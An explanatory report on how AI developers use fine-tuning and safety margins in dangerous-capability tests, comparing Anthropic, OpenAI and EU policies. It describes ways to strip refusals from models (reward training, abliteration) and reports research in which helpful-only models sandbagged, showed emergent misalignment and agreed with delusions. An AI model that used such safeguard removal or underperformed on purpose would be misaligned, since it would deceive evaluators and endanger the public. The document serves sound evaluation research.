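# Fine-tuning in Dangerous-Capability Tests: What AI Developers Report and the Safety Buffers They Add

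## What a dangerous-capability test has to show

A dangerous-capability test measures how well an AI model performs tasks that are relevant to catastrophic harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in critical software or troubleshooting work on a pathogen. Developers run these tests before releasing frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. Government institutes and independent groups also run their own. A developer can argue that a model needs no special protection if its scores are low enough, but has to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back if they are high.

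Whether a capability counts as dangerous depends on who can use it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for a person without centrifuges but may greatly help a state that has them. CSIS also distinguishes dangerous capability from misalignment, in which a model behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if its user is malicious.

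Testers use proxy tasks because they cannot ask a model to build a weapon. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes the usual method. Testers start from an unacceptable outcome, list the strategies that could lead to it, and design a harmless task that a model would have to manage before it could carry out a given strategy. For a break-in to a company's servers, the task might be to spot authentication flaws from a list of relevant information. Testers often look for precursors, which are skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that this works only if enough time and computing power separate the precursor from the dangerous skill for somebody to notice and stop.

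### The claim, and the documents that carry it

A developer usually wants to claim that its model is below a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. It makes this promise in a frontier safety framework, a standing policy on catastrophic risk that sets out which risks the company tracks, where the thresholds lie, how it tests, and what it will do when a model reaches one. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also lists frameworks from Meta and xAI. In the European Union, signatories to a voluntary Code of Practice commit to having such a framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the Code to 10 July 2025. The relevant part is the European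 Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

A system card is narrower, covering the developer's safety tests and results for a particular model at release. The Code adds a confidential counterpart, the Model Report, in which the developer must tell the EU's AI Office, among other things, how it got the model to perform in each test.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument for why the risk from a system is acceptable. A policy or a list of scores is not such an argument. Nuclear energy, aviation and railways have used safety cases for years. The writer breaks a broad claim ("this model does not create unacceptable cyber risk") into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it, and records how each step could fail. In the simplest kind, the inability argument, the developer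 claims that the system could not do the harmful thing even with every safeguard removed.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected developers to rely on inability arguments early on and to lose them later, as models crossed one threshold after another. That seems right for any single threshold. But the Code requires signatories to define, for each risk they handle with tiers, at least one tier that the model has not reached. So a developer whose model has crossed one threshold still has to show that the model is below the next, again by arguing from a low score.

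### Why a low score is weak evidence

To show that a model has a capability, a developer only needs to demonstrate it. *Safety Cases* notes that showing the capability is absent is harder, because the model may not reveal what it can do. A failure on a test is therefore weaker evidence than a success.

METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published guidelines that sort failures by how easily a tester could fix them. "Spurious" failures have little to do with underlying ability. For example, a bug cuts off the instructions, the model submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unused, or it refuses on ethical grounds. METR expects small amounts of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples) to remove ethical refusals. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious fix.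 A middle category, "tradeoffs", covers habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. METR tells testers to fix every spurious failure or count the run as a success. It called the scheme a set of reasoned guesses and had not validated the categories experimentally, but the treatment of refusals does not depend on the finer distinctions.

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Under-elicitation occurs when a result falls short of what better elicitation would have produced. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, states that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration.

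### One model, three scores

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how much the configuration can change the result. A developer has a test of one dangerous skill and has decided that a score of 65% would mean the model had reached the capability threshold. The developer tests the same model in different states.

| State of the model | Score | Apparent room below 65% |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 20% | 45 points |
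| Helpful-only | 45% | 20 points |
| After task-specific fine-tuning | 60% | 5 points |

The released model scores 20% largely because it refuses, so on many of the questions the testers can't tell whether it knew the answer. A helpful-only model, which is a version trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests, scores 45%. The developer then uses task-specific fine-tuning, which means training the model on tasks of the same kind as those in the test but not on the test questions themselves, and the score rises to 60%.

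A system card that reported only the 20% would badly mislead readers about the model, even though theFIGURE is accurate for that run. The 45% is fairer, but an attacker with some training data and rented hardware might recover another 15 points. Real gaps may be larger or smaller than these.

### The inequality

Even the 60% does not settle the matter, because the developer is making a claim about what people will be able to do with the model after release. The condition it has to meet is

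**S + U + G < T**

*S* is the measured score, and its meaning depends on which version of the model the developer tested.

*U*, the allowance for under-elicitation, is how many more points a relevant attacker could have got from the model on the day of the test than the testers did.

*G* stands for later gains. After the test, people will find better prompts, write better tools and publish better training methods, which will let the same model do more than it did in the test.

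*T* is the capability threshold, expressed as a score on the test. The conversion from threshold to score can be wrong. Goemans and colleagues suggest making it by measuring how people of different skill levels perform on the same tasks, but they warn that volunteers in a study may not resemble real attackers.

The inequality summarizes a procedure in an example evaluation protocol from METR (2024). Evaluators run the tests, combine the results into a score, and adjust that score for further elicitation and scaling before comparing it with the threshold. The Code of Practice similarly requires its signatories to apply a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the assessment.

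In the example, a developer that starts from 60% has 5 points left for *U* and *G* together. Suppose it allows 3 points for what its fine-tuning missed and 4 for later gains. The total is 67%, and the claim fails even though no version of the model scored above the threshold. A developer that starts from the helpful-only 45% appears to have 20 points left, but its *U* now has to cover the 15 points that fine-tuning would have added. Without doing the fine-tuning, it does not know that the figure is 15. Much of the case for fine-tuning in a test is that it turns part of *U* from a guess into a measurement. Deciding how much to set aside for *G* is a separate and hard problem.

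Two complications apply to *S* itself, and the first is chance. If the test consisted of 100 independent pass-or-fail attempts, a score of 60% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50% to 70%, which includes the threshold even before any allowance is added. In such a case, METR advises repeating the runs, with a correction for stopping early, until the whole interval lies below the threshold, or else treating the model as above it.

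The other complication is that five points on a percentage test may be a small step in one part of the range and a large one in another, so adding and subtracting points is only an approximation. To try to avoid this problem, METR's protocol groups tasks by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the level before. The evaluator adds up the success rates across the levels to get a number *L* and converts it into a time horizon of 4^*L*/60 hours. A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the first five levels, and on none above them, gets an *L* of about 3.3 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. METR wanted an evenly spaced measure partly so that evaluators could state a safety buffer (the distance between the test result that triggers action and the threshold) in the same units, but it said it had not tested whether the measure is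 evenly spaced.

### Testing capability and testing safeguards

The 20% in the example reflects how the released model behaves, so it is a measurement of the model's safeguards. It is a poor one, because nobody tried to get past the refusals.

A capability test measures what a model can do without its safeguards, while a safeguard test measures how well those safeguards withstand someone trying to defeat them. *Safety Cases* illustrates the corresponding arguments with a diamond that may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability) or because the robber is in jail (control). Evidence about the safeguards, which correspond to the jail, doesn't show what the model could do without them.

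Safety arguments sometimes group a model's inability to cause harm with its refusal to do so. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two examples of an "intrinsic" argument: that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, and that its training makes it refuse disallowed instructions across the tested scenarios. These belong in separate categories, because a modification can remove the refusals. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing chemical, biological and cyber capabilities, warns that a developer can improve a model's safety score by tuning its refusals or the filter in front of it, without changing the underlying capability.

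The Code of Practice treats the capability and safeguard tests separately, and fine-tuning is used in both. It is one of the techniques signatories can use to minimize under-elicitation in capability tests, and a form of attack that safeguards have to withstand. Signatories must then compare, in the Model Report, the risk with safeguards in place against the risk with the model fully elicited. In the example, they would remeasure the 20% under a proper attack on the safeguards and compare the result with the 60%.

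Which result matters more depends on how the model is released. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can remove the refusals, and the developer can rely on little except a capability claim. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, a control argument becomes possible, though *Safety Cases* makes secure weights a precondition.

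### What fine-tuning adds to prompting and scaffolding

Prompting changes the text the model receives, for example by adding clearer instructions, worked examples or a request to reason step by step. Scaffolding is the software around the model, which may let it run commands, browse the web, keep notes on a long task or divide the work among several copies of itself. Unlike prompting and scaffolding, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it requires access to them or to a service through which the developer trains the model on a customer's data.

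A thorough test combines all of these techniques. Developers' policies also distinguish between them. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that lists fine-tuning on the capability under test separately from prompting and scaffolding. But developers have not always treated fine-tuning as a necessary part of testing. A commenter on *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a LessWrong post, objects to counting training on similar tasks as a bonus, arguing that machine-learning researchers have long used such training to find the most a general model can do on a specific task.

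### Two reasons to fine-tune

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two purposes that testers often run together.

One purpose of elicitation is to stand in for a human attacker. The testers do to the model what a malicious person might do, and if they are at least as capable as that person, their result should be at least as high. The Code similarly tells signatories to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors. The test therefore depends on assumptions about the attacker's skill, money and access. An outsider, for example, cannot fine-tune a model if its weights are secure and its developer sells no fine-tuning service. METR would still have testers fine-tune the model in that case, because it is hard to predict how far clever prompting and tooling might take a large group of determined users.

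The other purpose is to rule out that the model is underperforming, which matters even if no attacker will have access to the weights. A model might underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or because of a habit that ordinary training left in place. METR also mentions the worry that a company might adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the relevant ability. Redwood Research argues that helpful-only training should remove an aversion to harmful tasks, since the aversion will show up in many places during that training, but that it may miss underperformance confined to a few important tasks. Training on the dangerous task itself targets the underperformance where it would occur.

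Fine-tuning that teaches the model something new can suit one purpose but not the other. A tester standing in for an attacker can accept it, because the attacker could have taught the model the same thing. It is a problem for a tester who wants to know what the model could already do, because, as Redwood Research points out, even a weak model can learn a narrow trick if someone trains it on that trick directly. Using training tasks less like the test makes this less likely, but it also makes it easier for a model to hold back only on the test.

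## Choosing the attacker the test must match

Testers must first decide which attacker to imitate. It could be a student typing questions into a chat window, or a funded team with its own copy of the model's weights. The attacker's access matters because it determines what they can change about the model.

### Four kinds of access

| Access | What the attacker can change | What the developer still controls |
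|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, through an app or a programming interface | Prompts and scaffolding | The weights, refusals, filters, monitoring and the attacker's account |
| A fine-tuning service | Prompts and scaffolding, plus the weights indirectly, through the choice of training data | Which data the service accepts, checks on the resulting model, and the account |
| Stolen weights | Everything, on the attacker's own hardware | Nothing in the stolen copy, though the training methods may still be secret |
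| Openly released weights | Everything, and anybody else can do the same | Nothing in the copies people have downloaded |

An attacker limited to ordinary use may still find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A good enough jailbreak gives the attacker something close to the helpful-only model. In the earlier example, the score that matters for this attacker is therefore closer to the helpful-only model's 45% than to the released model's 20%. An attacker with any of the other kinds of access may also be able to train the model on the dangerous task, which raises the score to 60% in the example.

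A developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and reject it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) called for any automated fine-tuning service to filter its data and automatically test whether training had weakened the model's harmlessness. For models at its next risk level, Anthropic wanted experts to attack every form in which it offered the model, including fine-tuning and released weights, without finding any practically important catastrophic misuse. It warned that passing this test might be difficult or impossible if the weights were public or the fine-tuning was unmoderated.

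Someone with stolen weights can make the same changes as someone who downloaded them legally. But a thief has to get past the developer's security, which skilled or well-funded groups are more likely to manage, and then fine-tune the model without much outside help. Anyone can download openly released weights, and people who can't fine-tune a model themselves can download a version that someone else has fine-tuned. A test that assumes an unskilled user of an open model should therefore still use the kind of fine-tuned version that a skilled person might share.

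Access can also change after the test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a decision to enable fine-tuning on an existing model or release its weights can require a new assessment. A developer gets no such warning before a theft. Anthropic said in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it included headroom in case someone stole the model in the months after testing or modified it through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, and that these effects were very difficult to estimate.

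Attackers can also combine kinds of access. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on the outputs of safeguarded models. In a hazardous domain, this recovered about 40% of the capability gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model. A developer that tests its closed model only for direct misuse would miss this route.

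### The 1% rule

In 2023 Anthropic set a limit on how much extra work could count. Its policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, and a model belonged at level 3 if it could do either of two things: substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of replicating itself without human help. The model did not have to do them as it stood. It also qualified if someone could get it there with additional post-training work costing less than 1% of the total training cost:

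**E < 0.01 × C**

Here *E* is the cost of the additional work and *C* is the total training cost. The work could include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and prompt engineering, done with the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time.

The limit is $1 million for a training run that cost $100 million, and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion. If an AI chip costs $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, enough to run 100 chips for almost seven months. $10 million would pay for 1,000 chips for the same time.

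Anthropic thought that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove a model's safety training for less than 1% of the training cost, so it concluded that refusals were probably irrelevant to whether a model belonged at level 3. It wanted the level to reflect the model's underlying knowledge and abilities in case someone stole the weights. For level 3, it considered attacks by hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies. It left states, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing, for higher levels.

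A numerical rule lets outsiders compare what a developer spent on elicitation with what it spent on training, if the developer publishes both figures. But the 1% was part of the definition of a dangerous model, so a developer that spent 0.1% and found nothing would still have had to argue that spending the full 1% would not have changed the result.

The main weakness of the rule is that it ties the attacker's budget to the developer's. Suppose a criminal group can spend $3 million on improving a stolen model. That is 3% of the cost of a $100 million model, which is above the rule's 1% limit, but only 0.3% of the cost of a $1 billion model, which is well within it. The rule covers an attacker only if the model cost more than 100 times the attacker's budget to train, which for this group means more than $300 million. The problem gets worse as training becomes cheaper. If another developer later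 trains an equally capable model for $30 million, the limit falls to $300,000, while the group still has $3 million.

A sum of money is also a poor measure of expertise. An experienced machine-learning researcher may achieve more with $50,000 than a novice would with $1 million, and a terrorist group may be unable to hire that researcher at any salary. Data is hard to price too. A developer can pay specialists to write training examples, but a state weapons programme may already have records that no specialist would hand over. An attacker can also download datasets and tools that were expensive for others to produce. The rule sets no time limit either, so a group could wait for chips to become cheaper and buy more computing power with the same money.

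Anthropic dropped the rule in October 2024. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the old method as using 1% of *compute* for elicitation, although the 2023 text says 1% of training *cost*. The difference matters because a budget in dollars can also pay for data and expert help. Anthropic said it made the change because specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It replaced the 1% figure and a fixed safety buffer with more general requirements, including matching the efforts it expected from potential adversaries.

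### Anthropic's "realistic attackers"

By version 2.2, in May 2025, the requirement was that Anthropic's researchers, given "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", should fail to get sufficiently useful results from the model. The word "extrapolate" leaves room for testers to use fewer resources than an attacker would and estimate the difference. Anthropic did not say how large that difference could be.

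The policy was more definite about access. Anthropic told its testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and so to test models without harmlessness training or other safety mechanisms that could hide a capability. It also said it would consider what an attacker might gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. It promised at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals, which would produce something like a helpful-only model. Under version 2.2, testers decided whether to train a model on the dangerous task itself by judging what a realistic attacker would do.

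Anthropic also said that it would anticipate improvements in "widely accessible" techniques, which it defined as those available to a moderately resourced group because they do not require large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. This is a lower standard of skill than the 2023 one, which counted the best techniques Anthropic knew of and so presumably included its unpublished methods. The lower standard makes sense if a thief gets only the weights, but less so if the thief also gets the training code, and someone who has broken into a developer's servers might well look for both.

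The same policy lists the groups that Anthropic's level 3 security was meant to stop:

- hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees, apart from insiders with high-level access or state backing
- state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

State programmes that specifically target Anthropic were out of scope, as were the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level backing. Anthropic excluded them on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The security plan therefore depends on the capability test. If a state can steal the weights, the test has to measure what a state could do with them, and a test that only matches a moderately resourced group can't. The policy did have a threshold for substantial help to "moderately resourced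 state programs" with expert teams, but its elicitation rules did not describe a separate, stronger attacker for that threshold.

### The 2026 version

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, gives more detail about the people a model might help. For existing chemical and biological weapons, they are individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, Anthropic considers a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international universities.

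A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the rare expertise that such a team lacks. With the model, the team could design, test and deploy a weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline for comparison is a team with only the best AI models of 2023, so the threshold doesn't move each time somebody releases a better model.

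This is much clearer than "realistic attackers", but it doesn't specify how much testers should spend on elicitation. The millions of dollars have to pay for the whole programme, including laboratories, materials and staff. If a team with $5 million spent a fifth of it on improving the model, that would be $1 million, the same as the old 1% limit for a model that cost $100 million to train. If it spent a fiftieth, that would be $100,000. Anthropic also does not say what subjects the PhDs are in. Recent virology graduates would know what to ask the model and how to check its answers, but they might need help with fine-tuning. Machine-learning graduates might be able to fine-tune the model but not know what to ask it or how to check its answers.

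Anthropic's policy now describes the attacker more specifically but requires less elicitation. Version 3.4 no longer includes the minimum fine-tuning that version 2.2 required. Instead, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish its reasoning in regular Risk Reports. Its testers may still do everything that version 2.2 required, and more, but readers now have to check what Anthropic reports for each model to find out.

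### OpenAI and the European Code

OpenAI also starts from the attacker. Its 2025 framework says that evaluations should approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract. Testers use the most capable system settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects attackers to achieve and adjusts its testing to the access they will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights.

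In practice, OpenAI's approach could differ a good deal from Anthropic's 2025 approach, which assumed that somebody might steal the weights. OpenAI gives fine-tuning only as an example, and its testers may well do it in other cases. But the example suggests that they could skip task-specific fine-tuning when testing a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI deals with theft mainly through security controls, which its framework requires once a model reaches the High threshold. The framework would not require those controls for a model that falls just short of High in a test without fine-tuning, and anyone who stole that model could do the fine-tuning that the testers had left out. However, OpenAI says it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound and takes that uncertainty into account, so a cautious assessor could still classify such a model as High.

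OpenAI's thresholds also differ in whom the model helps. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat. That help is measured against the tools available in 2021. A model reaches the next threshold, Critical, if an expert can use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat by itself when connected to the right equipment.

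For cyberattacks, the Critical level depends mostly on what the model can do alone. OpenAI first placed a model at that level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It said that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An attacker using such a model needs little more than access and a goal, so their own hacking skill matters much less. The testers' skill still matters, because a poor scaffold could make the model look less capable than it is.

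The wording of these standards may change. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The EU's Code of Practice ties elicitation to the abilities of the relevant misuse actors, so it also avoids setting a number that would go out of date. But two developers can assume different attackers, do very different amounts of work, and both claim to meet the standard. To check either claim, an outsider needs to know who the assumed attacker was, what access they had, and how much the developer thought the attacker could spend.

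### When testers can stand in for attackers

Josh Clymer's essay for Redwood Research starts with a deployment in which the model, the software around it and the available techniques all stay fixed. He then compares the testers' labour and skill with those of the attackers they represent. In his example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists put together, and each contractor is probably more skilled than any of them. If the contractors can't get dangerous performance out of the model, the terrorists are unlikely to.

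The example is convincing because its attackers are so weak. Against an organised group, time matters as well as headcount. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that testing, and the decision based on it, should ideally take about a month. In that month, 100 contractors do 100 person-months of work. A lone attacker does 12 in a year, but a group of ten with stolen weights does 120. The contractors may still do better, since they can be more skilled and have more computing power, and the developer can tell them how it trained the model.

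Adding up person-months also assumes that the testers' work is useful. A hundred people who all try the same few prompts may learn less than five who each try a different way of training the model. The testers also need skills in the right field. Excellent machine-learning engineers may not recognize a model's correct answer to a hard virology question, or know which examples would help it improve.

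Clymer concedes that even a large test team is less capable than the whole open-source community, but he doesn't think this rules out the comparison. When that community publishes a better way to fine-tune or scaffold models, the testers can read about it at the same time as the terrorists, add it to their next test and stay ahead of the attackers they represent. The testers can't copy a method that a group develops itself and keeps secret, but a lone attacker is unlikely to have one.

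A single test can't include methods that nobody has invented yet. Clymer writes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community" as it improves its techniques over months or years. He suggests that developers forecast how much capabilities will improve and repeat the test as new methods appear. With each new test, developers treat the current state of the art as fixed for a while, so they can again compare labour and skill.

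Repeating the test protects people only if the developer can act on the result. While the weights are secure on its servers, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model when a new fine-tuning method pushes the score too high. After a theft or an open release, it can't change the copies that other people hold. A developer that plans to release weights therefore has to rely much more on a forecast made before the release.

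## Making a helpful-only model and checking that it complies

Testers need a version of the model that will answer their questions, whichever attacker they imitate. Refusals can completely hide a capability on one test and barely affect the results of another. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on four sets of biology questions. The released model rarely refused on three of the sets, but it scored 0.0 on the fourth, which called for long written answers, because it refused. After OpenAI trained the model to stop refusing and also trained it on biology tasks, it scored above human experts on the fourth set.

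### Two ways to get one

A developer can save a copy of the model before safety training, or it can take the finished model and remove the refusals.

The early copy takes almost no extra work to make, and testers can start on it while the rest of the training is still running. But it lacks whatever the model learns later. Developers now use the later stages of training to teach models to reason at length, write code and use tools, so an early copy may be much worse at a long task than the model the public will get. This matters little if safety training comes last, because the developer can save the copy just before it starts. If the developer instead mixes safety examples into all the later stages, every copy that has those skills will also have been trained to refuse.

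An early copy of a model may also refuse harmful requests. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), Khursheed, Sosis and Roger started with base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no training as assistants, and taught them to follow instructions using only harmless maths problems. The models also followed instructions on other subjects, but some often refused harmful requests, perhaps because they had read so many examples of chatbots refusing.

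Removing refusals from the finished model preserves most of the skills it gained later in training. Wallace and colleagues did this to gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and after some adjustments to the training it kept its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. This method requires an extra training run and a supply of harmful requests, and it risks damaging something else in the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders with the weights can do the same.

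A variant called refusal ablation, or "abliteration", takes less compute because it involves no training. It edits the model's weights to suppress a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing.

### What refusals hid in the Llama-3 models

FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, measured how much difference this makes in models of different sizes. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama-3 models, making two measurements on each before and after removing the refusals. They did not use a single test that pairs dangerous questions with correct answers, because publishing one could help an attacker.

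The researchers measured the model's accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge. They used the probability the model assigned to each of the four options, so a refusal could not lower the score. They also measured compliance, the share of 283 dangerous biology questions that the model answered instead of refusing. They multiplied accuracy by compliance to get a rough measure of "effective dangerous capabilities", and defined the safety gap as the difference in that product before and after the model was made helpful-only.

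These biology results are for models fine-tuned on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The products and gaps are calculated from the published accuracy and compliance figures.

| Size (billions of weights) | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
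| 8 | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 (Llama-3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the refusals never changed accuracy by more than a point, so Meta's safety training had left the knowledge in place. The gap doubled between the smallest model and the largest, but it shrank between 8 and 70 billion weights because the 70-billion model refused less to begin with. Llama-3.1, an earlier model of the same size, complied with 39% of the questions before any modification, and its gap was only 0.34. A small gap can therefore mean weak refusals rather than weak capability. The product after removal is a better guide to what an attacker would get, and it rose with every increase in size.

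Part of that rise came from greater compliance rather than knowledge. Between the smallest and largest models, accuracy rose by about half and compliance after fine-tuning rose by almost two-fifths. The results also depended heavily on how refusals were removed. Refusal ablation raised the 8-billion-parameter model's compliance to 98%, so its accuracy multiplied by its compliance was 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the fine-tuned 405-billion-parameter model. The larger model was still refusing a fifth of the questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues did not manage to produce a good ablated version of it, so these scores do not show that the smaller model is more dangerous.

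Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models showed a similar widening for a partly different reason. The two smallest already complied with about three-quarters of the dangerous biology questions, so they had few refusals to remove, while the two largest complied with about a fifth.

This 2025 result comes from 2024 models with fairly simple safety training. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models whose developers had tried to make the safeguards resistant to fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning on harmless data also removed many refusals, and 1,000 such examples raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance from 0% to 86%. That finding may already be out of date, because compliance with harmful requests stayed low when Khursheed and colleagues ran a comparable control on newer models.

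More recent measurements compare individual models rather than a range of sizes. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its cyber tests without safeguards, but the two performed about the same with safeguards, so the second set of scores alone would not have shown the improvement. Refusals do not always hide a dangerous capability. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the level needed to run an influence campaign autonomously, a task that the fully trained model refused. Some released models refuse so little that testing a helpful-only version would add almost nothing. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that refusal rates on dangerous biology questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100% across 52 models.

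### Side effects of removing refusals

Khursheed and colleagues examined five existing helpful-only models: versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, an open model called Jinx built on Qwen3-32B, and an abliterated Qwen3.5. The developers have not published how they trained most of these models. The tests covered harmful requests, questions that reveal a model's broader values, false beliefs expressed by users, political censorship, and deliberate underperformance.

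Most of the models complied with almost every harmful request, but the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and also refused in several other tests. Opus 4.5 did the same to a lesser extent.

Refusals also varied by subject. In the comments under their post, one of the researchers gave figures for questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Sonnet 4.5 refused none of these. Jinx refused about 5% when it reasoned before answering, and 6% when it did not. The ordinary Qwen3.5 refused about 21% and gave answers in line with the party's views on another 72.5%. Its abliterated version refused none, but 96.5% of its answers followed the party line, so ablation had ended the refusals without making the answers more candid. A tester in biology or cybersecurity could likewise find that a model now gives bad answers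 to questions it used to refuse.

The other problems concerned how the models behaved once they complied:

- Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given, and called it inappropriate.
- Most of the models were hard to steer. They went on helping with harmful requests even when their instructions told them to refuse, although they could follow other instructions.
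- Jinx, the abliterated Qwen and, much more rarely, Sonnet 4 showed emergent misalignment, which means that training on a narrow kind of behaviour had made them behave badly elsewhere. Jinx suggested crimes in reply to ordinary questions. Sonnet 4 mostly wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users more.
- Many of them agreed with users who described delusions.
- Opus 4.5 sandbagged on simple arithmetic much more often than the released version, in a test where its instructions gave it a goal and other information suggested that a high score would interfere with that goal. The other helpful-only models sandbagged less than their released counterparts or about as much.

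To see where these faults came from, Khursheed and colleagues trained helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They trained them on examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus maths problems to preserve general ability. Many of the same faults appeared, and misalignment generally increased as training went on. The control models, which had the same amount of fine-tuning on harmless data, showed no egregious misalignment, so the likely cause is the compliance examples rather than fine-tuning in general.

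Each fault would affect a capability score differently.

| Fault | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remaining refusals | Lowers it, if the tester marks refusals as wrong |
| Regret | None on a single answer, but on a long task the model might stop partway or take back earlier work |
| Poor steerability | Little direct effect, though it suggests that the training broke the refusals without making the model better at following instructions |
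| Emergent misalignment | Unpredictable, because the model may pursue something other than the task |
| Agreeing with false claims | Lowers it on tasks that require the model to find a mistake |
| Sandbagging | Lowers it, and the wrong answers can look like honest failures |

Khursheed and colleagues reduced several of these faults by writing a description of a consistent helpful-only character and training models on questions about it. In one variant, they also trained on synthetic documents based on the description. The models expressed less regret, showed less misalignment and followed instructions to refuse, while still complying with harmful requests otherwise. They still often agreed with delusions. The variant trained on documents also sandbagged significantly more than both the ordinary models and the other helpful-only versions, occasionally even when its instructions gave it no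 goal. For a capability test, sandbagging could be a worse fault than the ones the training reduced, because a deliberately wrong answer may be harder to see in a transcript than expressed regret.

Misalignment can also grow if testers fine-tune the model further. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a helpful-only GPT-4o that gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before further training. Fine-tuning it on certain datasets, including harmless ones written by people, raised that rate by up to a factor of three. Testers who start from a helpful-only model should therefore check for misalignment again after each round of training.

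### Checks before the real test

Testers should first measure the refusal rate on the test's own questions. A general set of harmful prompts is a poor substitute because a model can comply fully on one subject and refuse often on another, as Sonnet 4.5's record shows. Testers should also use the same settings as in the real test, because the models that Khursheed and colleagues trained had more problems when they answered without reasoning first.

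Some refusals come from a filter that developers often put in front of a model, which can block a request before the model processes it. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports refusals on 60% of routine biology tasks in one configuration of GPT-5.5. The filter blocked 40% of the tasks, and the model itself refused another 20%. Training the model further against refusals would not have removed the filter's blocks, so testers need to switch the filter off or at least count its blocks separately.

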